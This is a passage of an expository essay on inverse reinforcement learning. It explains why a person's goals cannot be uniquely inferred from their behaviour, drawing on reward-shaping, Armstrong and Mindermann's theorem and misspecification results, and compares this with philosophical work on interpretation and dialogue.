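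Cao and colleagues want to infer people's reward functions because these help to predict what people will do when circumstances change. A learner that only had to copy people would not need them. Suppose a man drives to work by the coast road every day, either because he likes the view or because he is avoiding a toll on the motorway. His behaviour is the same in both cases, but if the government abolished the toll, he would probably switch to the motorway only if he had been avoiding it.

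Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. These functions satisfy a set of inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action, requiring the agent's action to lead to at least as much total reward as the alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so a man who pumps water all day does as well as one who sits in the shade.

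Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions "degeneracy". They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out the zero reward. The rule is sensible, but it reflects the researchers' view of what makes a good explanation, and nothing in the behaviour supports it.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward either. An agent that wants nothing may do anything, including exactly what an agent with strong wishes would do. A learner that always recognised the indifferent agent would therefore misjudge the agent with strong wishes when the two behaved identically.

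Amin and Singh are less worried about another ambiguity, which arises because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. They compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars, and the added amount to background income that the agent gets whatever it does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the agent the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a learner that cannot choose between them has missed nothing about the agent.

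### Different rewards, same behaviour

Other ambiguities are harder to dismiss as a matter of units. Designers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a machine while it learns, which they call reward shaping, and the additions can accidentally teach it to do the wrong thing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of addition that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state any number at all, called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

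discount × potential of the next state − potential of the present state

Take an agent in a state S with two available actions. "Stay" earns 0 and returns the agent to S, while "go" earns 1 and ends the process. The discount is 0.9. Now give S a potential of 5 and the end a potential of 0. Staying earns an extra 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, so its reward falls from 0 to −0.5. Going earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, so its reward falls from 1 to −4. The totals for three plans are:

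| Plan | Original total | Total after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 1 | −4 |
| Stay once, then go | 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1 |
| Stay forever | 0 | −0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −5 |

Going at once is best in both columns. Every plan loses 5, the potential of the starting state, because the potential added on entering any later state is subtracted on leaving it. The same cancellation happens for any other choice of potentials, so infinitely many reward functions lead to this policy.

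The two reward functions describe very different wants. In the original, going is attractive and staying is neutral. After shaping, going is much more unpleasant than staying, and the agent goes only because the smaller unpleasantness of staying would never end. Similarly, two men who leave a party at once might give different answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" One might be looking forward to his walk home, while the other hates walking home but would hate an endless party more.

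Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than shaping of this kind or multiplication by a positive number can make a different policy optimal. Designers can use the theorem to identify hints that are safe to give a machine, but each safe hint is also a difference in rewards that an observer may never be able to recover from optimal behaviour.

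### Coffee and carelessness

All the agents so far have chosen perfectly. A common way to allow for mistakes is the logistic choice rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain. If a woman chooses between coffee and tea every morning, it gives

P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × *d*))

where *d* is how much more reward she gets from coffee and *β* measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a version for decisions with later consequences, in which the agent is called Boltzmann-rational.

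Suppose she takes coffee 73 per cent of the time. The rule gives 73 per cent when *β* × *d* equals 1. She may want coffee much more than tea but choose carelessly, with *d* = 10 and *β* = 0.1. Or she may prefer coffee only slightly and choose very carefully, with *d* = 0.1 and *β* = 10. Only the product affects her behaviour, so observing a million more mornings would make the estimate of 73 per cent more precise without helping the learner work out how strongly she prefers coffee.

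Her other choices help if she makes them with equal care. If she takes coffee over water 88 per cent of the time, the product of *β* and the gap is 2, so the gap between coffee and water is twice the gap between coffee and tea, whatever *β* is. The learner still lacks a unit, but this is as harmless as not knowing whether prices are in dollars or cents. The ambiguity becomes harmful if her care varies. If she chooses her drink half asleep and her flat wide awake, a learner without both values of *β* cannot determine whether coffee matters more to her than a balcony.

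A chooser who never made mistakes would reveal even less about how strongly she preferred coffee, because she would take it every morning whether *d* was 10 or 0.1. If she sometimes takes tea by mistake, those choices help show how strong her preference is, but only to someone who already knows how error-prone she is.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The logistic rule treats mistakes as random. People also make systematic mistakes, such as overconfidence and poor planning, and a learner that treats these as noise will misinterpret them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer without assuming anything about how rational a person is. Such a learner has to infer both the person's reward function and what they call the planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes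 all of the person's good sense, biases and forgetfulness.

They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy. It already knows what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise, so it has nothing further to learn by watching. If the model's actions include speech, it even knows what the person would reply to any question. Its task is to split the policy into a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that fit together:

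*p*(*R*) = policy

Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night, then switches it off every morning and sleeps until seven. Most people would say she wants to get up early but is weak-willed at six. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other ways to split any policy into goals and a method of choosing actions, and each would explain everything she does.

On the rational reading, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the highest reward. So she wants both to set the alarm and to switch it off. On the anti-rational reading, she gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward. She hates setting the alarm and switching it off, but does both because she always acts against her own wishes. On the indifferent reading, every reward is zero and her planner would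 produce the same routine for any reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses the indifferent reading, in which the planner outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. A learner that makes no assumptions about the woman's planner therefore cannot rule out that she wants to row in the Olympics or that she wants to annoy her cat.

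A machine that acted on its guess could do a lot of harm. Its regret is the reward it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the machine adopts, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the highest regret any policy could have under any reward function. The woman's behaviour has excluded no reward functions, so the machine cannot rule out that this one is hers.

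### Why simplicity does not help

Far-fetched hypotheses fit the data in every science, and scientists usually reject them in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann expected readers to propose the same solution here, and they spend most of their paper explaining why it fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

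Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy has 10,000 lines. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour must together take at least about 10,000 lines, because adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns them into a program for the policy. If they took only 5,000 lines, the policy would also have a program of about 5,000 lines, so the shortest could not have 10,000.

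The three strange readings all come close to this minimum. For the indifferent reading, a programmer takes the 10,000 lines and adds a few that set the rewards to zero and output the policy regardless. For the rational reading, the programmer instead adds a few lines that give 1 to the action the policy picks and 0 to the others, then choose the action with the highest score. The anti-rational reading uses the same lines with two minus signs added.

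The sensible reading probably takes more to specify, because it has to include how weak-willed the woman is, in which situations, and how her other biases affect her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would need to explain why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was in that person.

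They also argue that much of this information comes from whoever is judging the policy, not from the policy itself. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. So a sensible interpretation of the woman's mornings would also reflect the culture and history of the person who made it.

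Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. It could be wrong if the woman's brain computes something like values and makes plans to achieve them. The shortest program for her behaviour may then already contain something close to the sensible reading, and extracting it would take only a few extra lines. But the sensible reading would then be only about as simple as the strange ones, so a preference for simplicity would still not select it.

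The result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. For any planner and reward function that fit the policy, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before using them. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. So even if a preference for simplicity led a learner to the sensible reading, it would hardly favour that reading over one in which the woman wants the exact opposite.

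One valid objection to the measure of simplicity is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading is the single character 0 and every alternative is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations like reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". However, anyone who designed a language to favour the sensible reading would already have to know what that reading was.

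They also consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones, and sketch a proof that the indifferent reading would still do well, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three strange readings, but it would still allow a reading that applies the indifferent one to half of the situations and the rational one to the other half.

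### How people manage

People regularly infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that are stronger than a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wishes are likely. They see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

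Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and must decide whether to call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing a large pot, in which case she is taking his confidence as a sign that he will win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

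Most people would watch a few more hands, especially one in which Alice knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but say that it already relies on many normative assumptions. One is presumably that Alice's wishes do not reverse whenever her planner does. This assumption is so natural that it is easy to miss, but a machine would lack it unless its designers or its training supplied it.

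Looking inside Alice's head would not by itself show what she wants. If her decisions came from a program that estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called when they were good, she would be after the money. If it estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called when they were bad, she would be after Bob. But to tell which program she runs, the observer has to know which variable really stands for the probability of winning, and variables in a brain have no labels to suggest what they represent.

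In a later post, *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong wrote that even an agent's complete algorithm does not determine its reward function. He thinks people understand each other because they have similar mental equipment for modelling other people, and that this equipment also leads them to attribute motives to the weather and the stock market. A commenter replied that a learner without special equipment could form the concept of human motivation from ten clear, labelled examples, just as it would learn what a doorknob is, with some doubtful cases at the edges. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents.

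The theorem does not rule out the commenter's method, because the labels add information that the policy lacks about how people interpret behaviour. In one proposed example, a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. This is the kind of assumption about planners that Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner needs. The two sides still disagree about whether the resulting concept would describe a fact about the person or a human habit of interpretation.

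### Changing the environment

If the learner may assume that it knows the planner, it can infer much more. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally and let the experimenter change its environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square, *x*. It may want only *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, and visit *y* whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. Watching the agent in that maze for longer would not reveal which. But the experimenter can move the walls and find that the agent goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is no more than four. This shows that the agent values *y*, and roughly how much compared with *x*.

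They proved that an experimenter with complete control over what each action leads to needs surprisingly few environments. The experimenter first pairs the states, so that an agent in either state of a pair can stay there or switch to the other. Its choice shows which state it values more. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. If this happens when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state, that state's value is about 70 per cent of the way from worst to best.

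One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,000 states, about 20 experiments would find the best and worst, and ten more would place all the others to within a thousandth of the distance between those two.

Nobody has that much control over a person's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many methods misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They reduced the uncertainty left by a single maze with an algorithm that chose a series of mazes, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

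The experimenter in effect asks the agent which of two things it prefers by making it choose between them. This goes beyond watching, but it is not dialogue, because the agent cannot ask what the experimenter means or object to the conclusions. The method also assumes that the agent has the same goals in every maze. That is reasonable for a simulated agent, but a person who noticed that someone kept changing her surroundings might start acting for the experimenter's benefit.

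Amin and Singh's result also depends on which reward functions they allow. Their rewards depend only on the agent's state, whereas shaping adds a reward that depends on both the current state and the next one, so they exclude most shaped rewards. If they had included them, no choice of walls could have distinguished a reward function from its shaped versions at the same discount.

### Two levels of patience

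Cao and colleagues study an agent whose mistakes follow a precise rule, much like the woman's choice of drinks, and assume that the learner knows how noisy the agent is. The learner also knows the policy, the environment and the discount. They found every reward function that fits. Let *v*(*s*) be any function that gives each state a number. Then exactly one reward function fits the policy and makes *v*(*s*) the total value that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards:

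reward(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − discount × average of *v* over the next states

Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *λ* is the amount of noise. The observed behaviour determines the first term. The other two have the same form as shaping, with −*v* as the potential, and the behaviour does not constrain them at all. This is because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to, and the policy combines the two.

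Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With ten states and three actions per state, the learner has to find 30 rewards. The three probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in all. The remaining ten unknowns correspond to the ten values of *v*.

Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents have the same reward function but different discounts, or act in sufficiently different environments, their two policies together generally determine the reward function up to an added constant. The agent in state S shows why the discount matters, although it makes no mistakes. With a discount of 0.9, it went at once both before and after shaping. A less patient agent, with a discount of 0.5, would behave differently under the shaped rewards of −0.5 for staying and −4 for going. Staying forever would give it a total reward of only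 −1, so it would stay. With the original rewards it would still go, so we could tell the two reward functions apart by observing it once.

It would be hard to use this with people, because a learner would need two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience, and would have to know how patient each of them is. Observing one person in two environments is more realistic, as long as the person's wishes do not change between them. The environments also need to differ enough that small errors in estimating the policies do not become large errors in the rewards. The theorem does offer a partial check on its assumptions, because if no reward function fits both policies, at least one assumption is false.

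Deadlines can also make an agent's rewards easier to infer. If an agent has a fixed number of steps left and the reward for each action stays the same, its behaviour will usually change as the end approaches, because it has less future to plan for and its choices reflect immediate rewards more directly. Cao and colleagues, who extended a result by Kim and colleagues, give the conditions under which these changes reveal the reward function up to a constant. The learner must know what the final state is worth, and the agent's possible actions must lead it through the states in sufficiently varied ways.

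These theorems are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because they all assume a planner. Without that assumption, adding more mazes, discounts and deadlines would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is already given what the person would do in all of them, and that behaviour still fits the reading that the person is indifferent.

### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

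A learner does not always need to identify the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for a particular use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. A machine that only has to decide whether the agent in state S should stay or go, at a discount of 0.9, can use the original and shaped rewards interchangeably, but a machine that has to advise the less patient agent cannot.

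They also describe an ambiguity that arises from chance. Suppose someone buys a raffle ticket, and the prize is equally likely to be a beach holiday or a skiing holiday. If the reward depends on which prize comes up, the purchase reveals only something about the average of the two. The buyer may like both, or may love the beach and dread skiing. A machine that only buys tickets for this person doesn't need to know which is true, but a machine that could choose the prize would.

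In this framework, a person's behaviour gives no evidence about the reward for a change that cannot happen in the environment where the learner observes her. Someone who has always lived in a bungalow has never shown how much she would mind falling downstairs. A learner might predict her behaviour in the bungalow perfectly and still lack that evidence when it helps her move to a house with stairs, unless it assumes that she resembles other people.

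Processing data cannot recover information about a reward function that the data lack. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a change to the reward function leaves a set of data unchanged, it also leaves unchanged anything computed from those data. If two reward functions produce the same complete policy, every film, summary or statistic based on that policy will be the same for both. Extra sources of data can help distinguish them only if they reflect a difference between the two that the policy does not.

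### Wrong models of the person

Identifiability theorems establish what a learner could infer if its model of the person were correct. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how a person's policy can differ from the model before the learner draws false conclusions about the reward function. They did this for the three most common models, in which people choose optimally, follow the logistic rule, or follow a related rule that favours randomness.

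Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, an agent with the shaped rewards for state S goes at once if its discount is 0.9. At 0.87 it stays, because it would lose about 3.85 in reward by staying forever and 4 by going. A learner that observes an agent with the 0.87 discount but assumes 0.9 will reject the correct reward function with complete confidence. More data would not correct the mistake, because the agent would keep staying.

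Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour, which limits how far better models can solve the problem. They developed general tools for finding out what a new model leaves ambiguous and how much error it can withstand. Researchers can use these tools to compare imperfect models before trusting one with real people.

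*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies this kind of analysis to agents whose patience depends on how close a reward is. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would wait 31 days for £110 rather than 30 days for £100. A constant daily discount rate can't produce both choices. Similarly, the woman with the alarm may think an early start is worth an hour's sleep at bedtime, but not at six in the morning. A learner that assumes a constant discount rate has to explain her behaviour in some other way, perhaps by concluding that she enjoys switching off alarms. One that allows the rate to vary can attribute it to a change in how she weighs the early start against the sleep.

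## Whether the impossibility claim is itself proved

An obvious objection to the anthropologists' case is that it rests on examples, which do not amount to a proof. The winks, the sheep raid and the photocopier show observers going wrong, or how they might, but not that every observer must go wrong, however long the record. A computer scientist who hopes to learn people's goals from their behaviour could accept all of these stories and carry on working.

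The objection is only partly right, because a single example can prove that something happens at least once. If a twitch and a wink are the same movement, a film of it does not always reveal whether the boy meant anything by it, and no theorem could make this more certain. But step 1 of the argument needs a claim about long and varied records, which one example cannot establish. Geertz moved quickly from the first claim to the second in *Thick Description*, the essay about the winks, when he called the difference between a twitch and a wink "unphotographable".

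Kapferer's argument from healing rituals has a similar gap. In the editorial that McCarty quotes, he credits "fieldwork intuition" with leading him to see that real intelligence comes from taking part. Years of fieldwork may well give someone good intuitions, but a sceptic cannot check them line by line, as one can check the theorems about reward functions. The next question is whether those theorems provide the proof that the examples lack.

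### Answers are behaviour too

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem appears to be the missing proof. It shows that, for every policy, behaviour does not constrain the reward function at all if the learner assumes nothing about the planner. They call the proof "trivial" and present the result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be (here, the reward function) from what is (the behaviour) without an extra assumption.

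But answering a question is also an action. A model of the woman with the alarm clock can include "says she wants to get up at six" among her actions, alongside "switches off the alarm", and the theorem then applies to her answers too. Whatever she says, one planner would produce it from a wish to get up early, and another from a wish to sleep until noon. If the theorem shows that watching her cannot reveal what she wants, it also shows that asking her cannot. An anthropologist who cited it to support step 3, the claim that only dialogue gives access to an act's meaning, would be ruling out dialogue as well as observation.

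Armstrong and Mindermann also reject the shortcut of letting people judge their own rationality. They argue that these judgements depend on people's histories and on how someone presents the issue, and they cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) used the similarity between speech and other behaviour to develop a general method for robots. The method treats almost everything a person does around a robot as a choice that reveals something about the reward function, whether the person compares two clips, pushes the robot's arm away, switches it off or tells it what to do. Even a neat row of shoes by the front door is evidence, because someone made the effort to arrange them.

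To interpret a person's choice, the robot needs the person's other options and what Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. Someone who presses the off switch could have left it alone, so the robot infers that she prefers it standing still to what it was about to do. A sentence like "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, so the grounding function translates it into the routes that avoid the water.

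Suppose a robot asks a woman whether it should go round her rug instead of taking the shorter route across it. She wants either to keep the rug clean or the robot to hurry, and the route that suits her is worth one more unit of reward to her than the other. With *β* = 1, the logistic rule from the coffee example gives a 73 per cent chance that she will say yes if she wants a clean rug, and a 27 per cent chance if she wants the robot to hurry. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that she wants a clean rug by 73/27, or about 2.7.

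If *β* is 0, her answers have nothing to do with her wishes, and a yes leaves the odds unchanged. If *β* is −1, she tends to say the opposite of what she wants, and a yes divides the odds by 2.7. The robot hears the same word each time and can't tell from it which *β* is correct. It would also misread an honest woman if its grounding function had "yes" and "no" swapped.

Asking her to compare courses of action does not remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues found that such comparisons, like demonstrations, can leave several reward functions that fit equally well, even with unlimited data. The formal results therefore support step 1 much better than step 3, because they show that a learner needs assumptions about the person but not that it needs to talk with her.

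### What a question adds

A better reply for defenders of dialogue is that asking a question changes what there is to observe. Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner the whole policy, including the person's replies to questions that nobody will ever ask. A real learner has only a record of situations that arose. A widower's neighbours could watch him for thirty years without finding out whether he would marry again, because nobody proposes to him or mentions the subject. Asking him once would reveal a part of his policy that the record lacked.

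Statisticians distinguish between observing a system and intervening in it. Amin and Singh's experimenter intervened by moving the walls of a maze, and a person intervenes by asking a question. Both choose the situation they want to learn about instead of waiting for it to occur.

The pump example shows how this could give dialogue a provable advantage. Suppose the learner must distinguish the assassin from the paid man who knows about the poison but is only doing his job. Film of the handle is equally probable for both men, so it never changes the odds. The learner then asks, "Would you stop if the water turned out to be clean?" If each man tells the truth nine times out of ten, the assassin says yes with probability 0.9 and the paid man with probability 0.1. A yes multiplies the odds on the assassin by nine.

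An assassin has a strong reason to lie. If he always says no, and the paid man still says no nine times out of ten, a no multiplies the odds on the assassin by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The learner gains almost nothing from that answer, although a yes would now rule out the assassin.

This proof establishes very little, even if the answers are honest, because the questioner can make an assumption about honesty while the watcher can assume nothing comparable. A fair comparison would have to state which intentions are possible and how people with those intentions act and speak. It would then have to show that two of these intentions would produce each record available to the watcher with the same probability, but lead to different answers to some question. The assumptions that make the answers informative must also not be enough for the watcher to succeed without asking.

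A proof of step 3 would also have to justify the word "only". It would have to rule out recorded speech, which a passive record often contains, though it need not. The man at the pump, for example, may have told his wife what he intended. It would also have to rule out interventions without words. Someone could clean the water supply, let both men see that the household stayed healthy, and watch which of them kept pumping. Asking questions is usually easier, and questions can cover situations that nobody could safely arrange, or plans for next year. But the answer to a hypothetical question shows only what people say they would do.

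An intervention can also create the evidence it seems to discover. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like the products. A leading question can have the same effect. A proof that asking reveals an existing intention would therefore need to assume that the question does not change the intention. The dialogical anthropologists would not always accept this assumption, because they thought that people form some meanings in conversation.

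### Interpreting the answer

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how a linguist could translate a completely unfamiliar language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a local person says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses it means "rabbit". When the next rabbit appears, he asks "Gavagai?" and notes whether people agree. He is already doing more than observing, because he chooses his questions and people can tell him he is wrong.

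Even so, "gavagai" might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and one of its stages, and anyone who points to one also points to the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to translate "the same". An unusual translation of that phrase can compensate for an unusual translation of "gavagai", just as a planner that minimises reward can compensate for a reversed reward function. He even has to guess which sounds mean yes and no. Quine suggested identifying "yes" by repeating people's statements back to them, on the assumption that they would usually agree.

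Quine concluded that incompatible translations of a language could each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say. Many philosophers find his alternative translations too contrived to take seriously. But if he was right, the problem affects dialogue as much as observation, because the linguist in his thought experiment can ask speakers anything for as long as he likes.

In the 1970s, Davidson applied a similar idea to people who speak the same language. A man sees a sailing boat called a ketch and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the boat's smaller mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. His words depend on what he believes and what he means, so the listener has to assume something about one to infer the other. A reward-learning machine has the same difficulty with a person's wishes and planner.

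Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which interpreters treat speakers as mostly correct and consistent by the interpreters' own standards. He thought charity was necessary because, without it, interpreters would have no basis for attributing beliefs or meanings to speakers.

David Lewis generalized the problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how these facts determined what Karl believed and wanted, and what his words meant. He then listed constraints on a good answer. For example, Karl's actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires, and those beliefs and desires should be reasonable for someone with his life history.

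Lewis did not expect two substantially different interpretations to satisfy all the constraints perfectly. He thought a proof that two could satisfy all the known constraints would show that philosophers had not yet found every constraint. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would probably not have worried him, because it is very unreasonable to interpret the woman as hating everything she does if she had an ordinary upbringing. Armstrong and Mindermann could agree, since they call such standards of reasonableness normative assumptions. The remaining disagreement is whether these constraints are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, or an interpreter adds them.

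Communication works much better in ordinary conversation than in Quine's example because the speakers already share a language, so neither has to construct a grounding function from nothing. It can still go wrong. Suppose a guest comes from a place where people politely refuse food twice before accepting it. His host offers him soup, he says no, and the host takes the bowl away. The guest could explain that he was being polite, but this helps only if the host takes the explanation at face value.

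### Whether minds have to be alike

If people rely on assumptions to understand both behaviour and speech, a machine will need some too. Rohin Shah edited a series of posts on teaching machines human values. In introducing one by Armstrong, he asked whether a machine could learn people's biases and rewards at the same time, and summarised Armstrong's answer as "Not without more assumptions."

Armstrong thinks people get these assumptions from mental equipment that is much the same in everyone. He also holds that goals are interpretations, which makes it hard to see how anyone could be wrong about them. In *Dehumanisation errors* (2020), he answers that people agree closely enough about one another's goals, and about their own, to have a rough "universal human theory of mind", and that an error is a departure from this standard. He accepts that the agreement is imperfect, which leaves some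 uncertainty that nobody can remove.

A broad outline may be enough to recognise that someone is thirsty or afraid, but it is less useful for distinguishing a thief from a man collecting a debt in sheep. The Berber tribesmen and the French officers had equally human minds, yet only the tribesmen seem to have understood what Cohen was doing. If Geertz's informant told the story accurately, similar minds were not enough for understanding him without a shared custom.

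Armstrong also thinks that aliens and humans would misjudge each other's motives "no matter how much information either of us had". His theorem does not prove this. It shows that nobody can derive the necessary assumptions from a policy alone, but someone might still teach them to an alien or build them into a machine.

Later in the discussion of *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Steve Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who compared human motivation to a doorknob, illustrated how the teaching might work with a newcomer's first day at a factory. The newcomer follows Alice, who occasionally says that the Big Machine is "flooping" and hits it. A flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and usually has a loose belt, but not always. The newcomer gradually learns what flooping is, although even Alice cannot decide some borderline cases. Byrnes thinks aliens could learn "wants to take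 a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, then "wants to braid their hair", and eventually the general idea of wanting.

He added that the more labelled examples learners have, the less their starting assumptions matter. With an astronomical number, they could look up the answer. In his view, the theorem mainly shows that people do not fit the model of an agent pursuing a reward function, and that there is no objectively best way to make them fit.

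Byrnes's method seems sound, but it depends on Alice, because the newcomer could study the belt and the noises for years without learning which of them she would call flooping. An anthropologist could fairly say that the aliens are learning from what people tell them. But they don't need a dialogue, since the newcomer in the story never asks Alice anything.

Another commenter doubted that minds had to be similar at all, pointing out that people have traded successfully with distant civilisations and can learn to read animals once they get used to their "tells". Both sides of that trade were human, so it is a weak test. Animals are a better one, but success with them mostly means predicting what they will do, which is different from knowing what they want.

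Designers can also give a machine a rough assumption to refine. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt, in which the machine first models the planner as almost rational, with random mistakes, and then adapts the model to fit an agent whose mistakes are systematic. The theorem does not prevent this, because the initial assumption supplies information that was not in the behaviour.

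### Language models as eavesdroppers

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, and that text contains an enormous number of actions labelled with the reasons for them. Novels, letters, advice columns and trial reports often describe what people did and say why they did it. This is observed behaviour that includes recorded speech. The writers were not addressing the model, and it could not ask them to explain. The model is in a similar position to the learner with the hidden microphone, but has millions of examples to learn from.

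If such a model can work out why someone is pumping water, that is evidence against the claim that a learner has to take part in dialogue. The weaker claim, that a learner must draw on dialogue at some point, could still be true, because much of what the model learned comes from people asking one another what they meant. The model's success also would not show what a model could learn from silent film alone.

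The text does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either. Strictly speaking, what people write about motives is more behaviour, and it fits the hypothesis that everyone always writes the opposite of the truth. A model can predict that people would call the woman with the alarm clock weak-willed, but that prediction does not show whether she is. Designers who ask the model what she wants and act on its output assume that people's descriptions of one another are roughly correct. This assumption is normative but modest, and almost everybody already makes it.

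Armstrong's standard treats a departure from the common human interpretation as an error, so a model that perfectly predicted this interpretation would make very few errors. The working definition of intention is stricter because it refers to the description the person herself would accept. If she sets an alarm and then goes back to sleep, everyone who knows her might agree that she is weak-willed, even though she set it only because she enjoys going back to sleep.

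A language model that has been turned into an assistant can also ask its users what they mean. It is no longer confined to observation, so its success in conversation does not directly test the argument's conclusion.

### A mathematical case against machine dialogue

If step 3 were correct, machines that could not converse would have no access to human intentions. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) claimed that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. They argued that the behaviour in human dialogues cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model. Since they considered mastery of dialogue necessary for artificial general intelligence, they concluded that artificial general intelligence is impossible too.

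Landgrebe and Smith described three "insurmountable hurdles". The first is that dialogues do not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. The second is that dialogues vary as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data to train a machine. The third is that much of what speakers mean is implicit, so a machine cannot learn it from the words alone. This resembles Geertz's point about the winks, but Landgrebe and Smith apply it to conversation.

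They supported the first hurdle by examining types of model in turn, including differential equations, several kinds of random process and several kinds of neural network, and found a reason why each would fail. Even a careful list can only show that the models on it do not work. To show that no model can work, they would need an argument that also covers models nobody has invented yet.

One of their reasons was that dialogues lack the Markov property, under which the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state. What someone says now may depend on a remark from an hour ago. But a modeller can include the whole conversation so far in the present state, as Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote. Hardly any state then occurs twice, so the learner has to generalise from similar conversations. Experiments would have to show how well a machine can do this.

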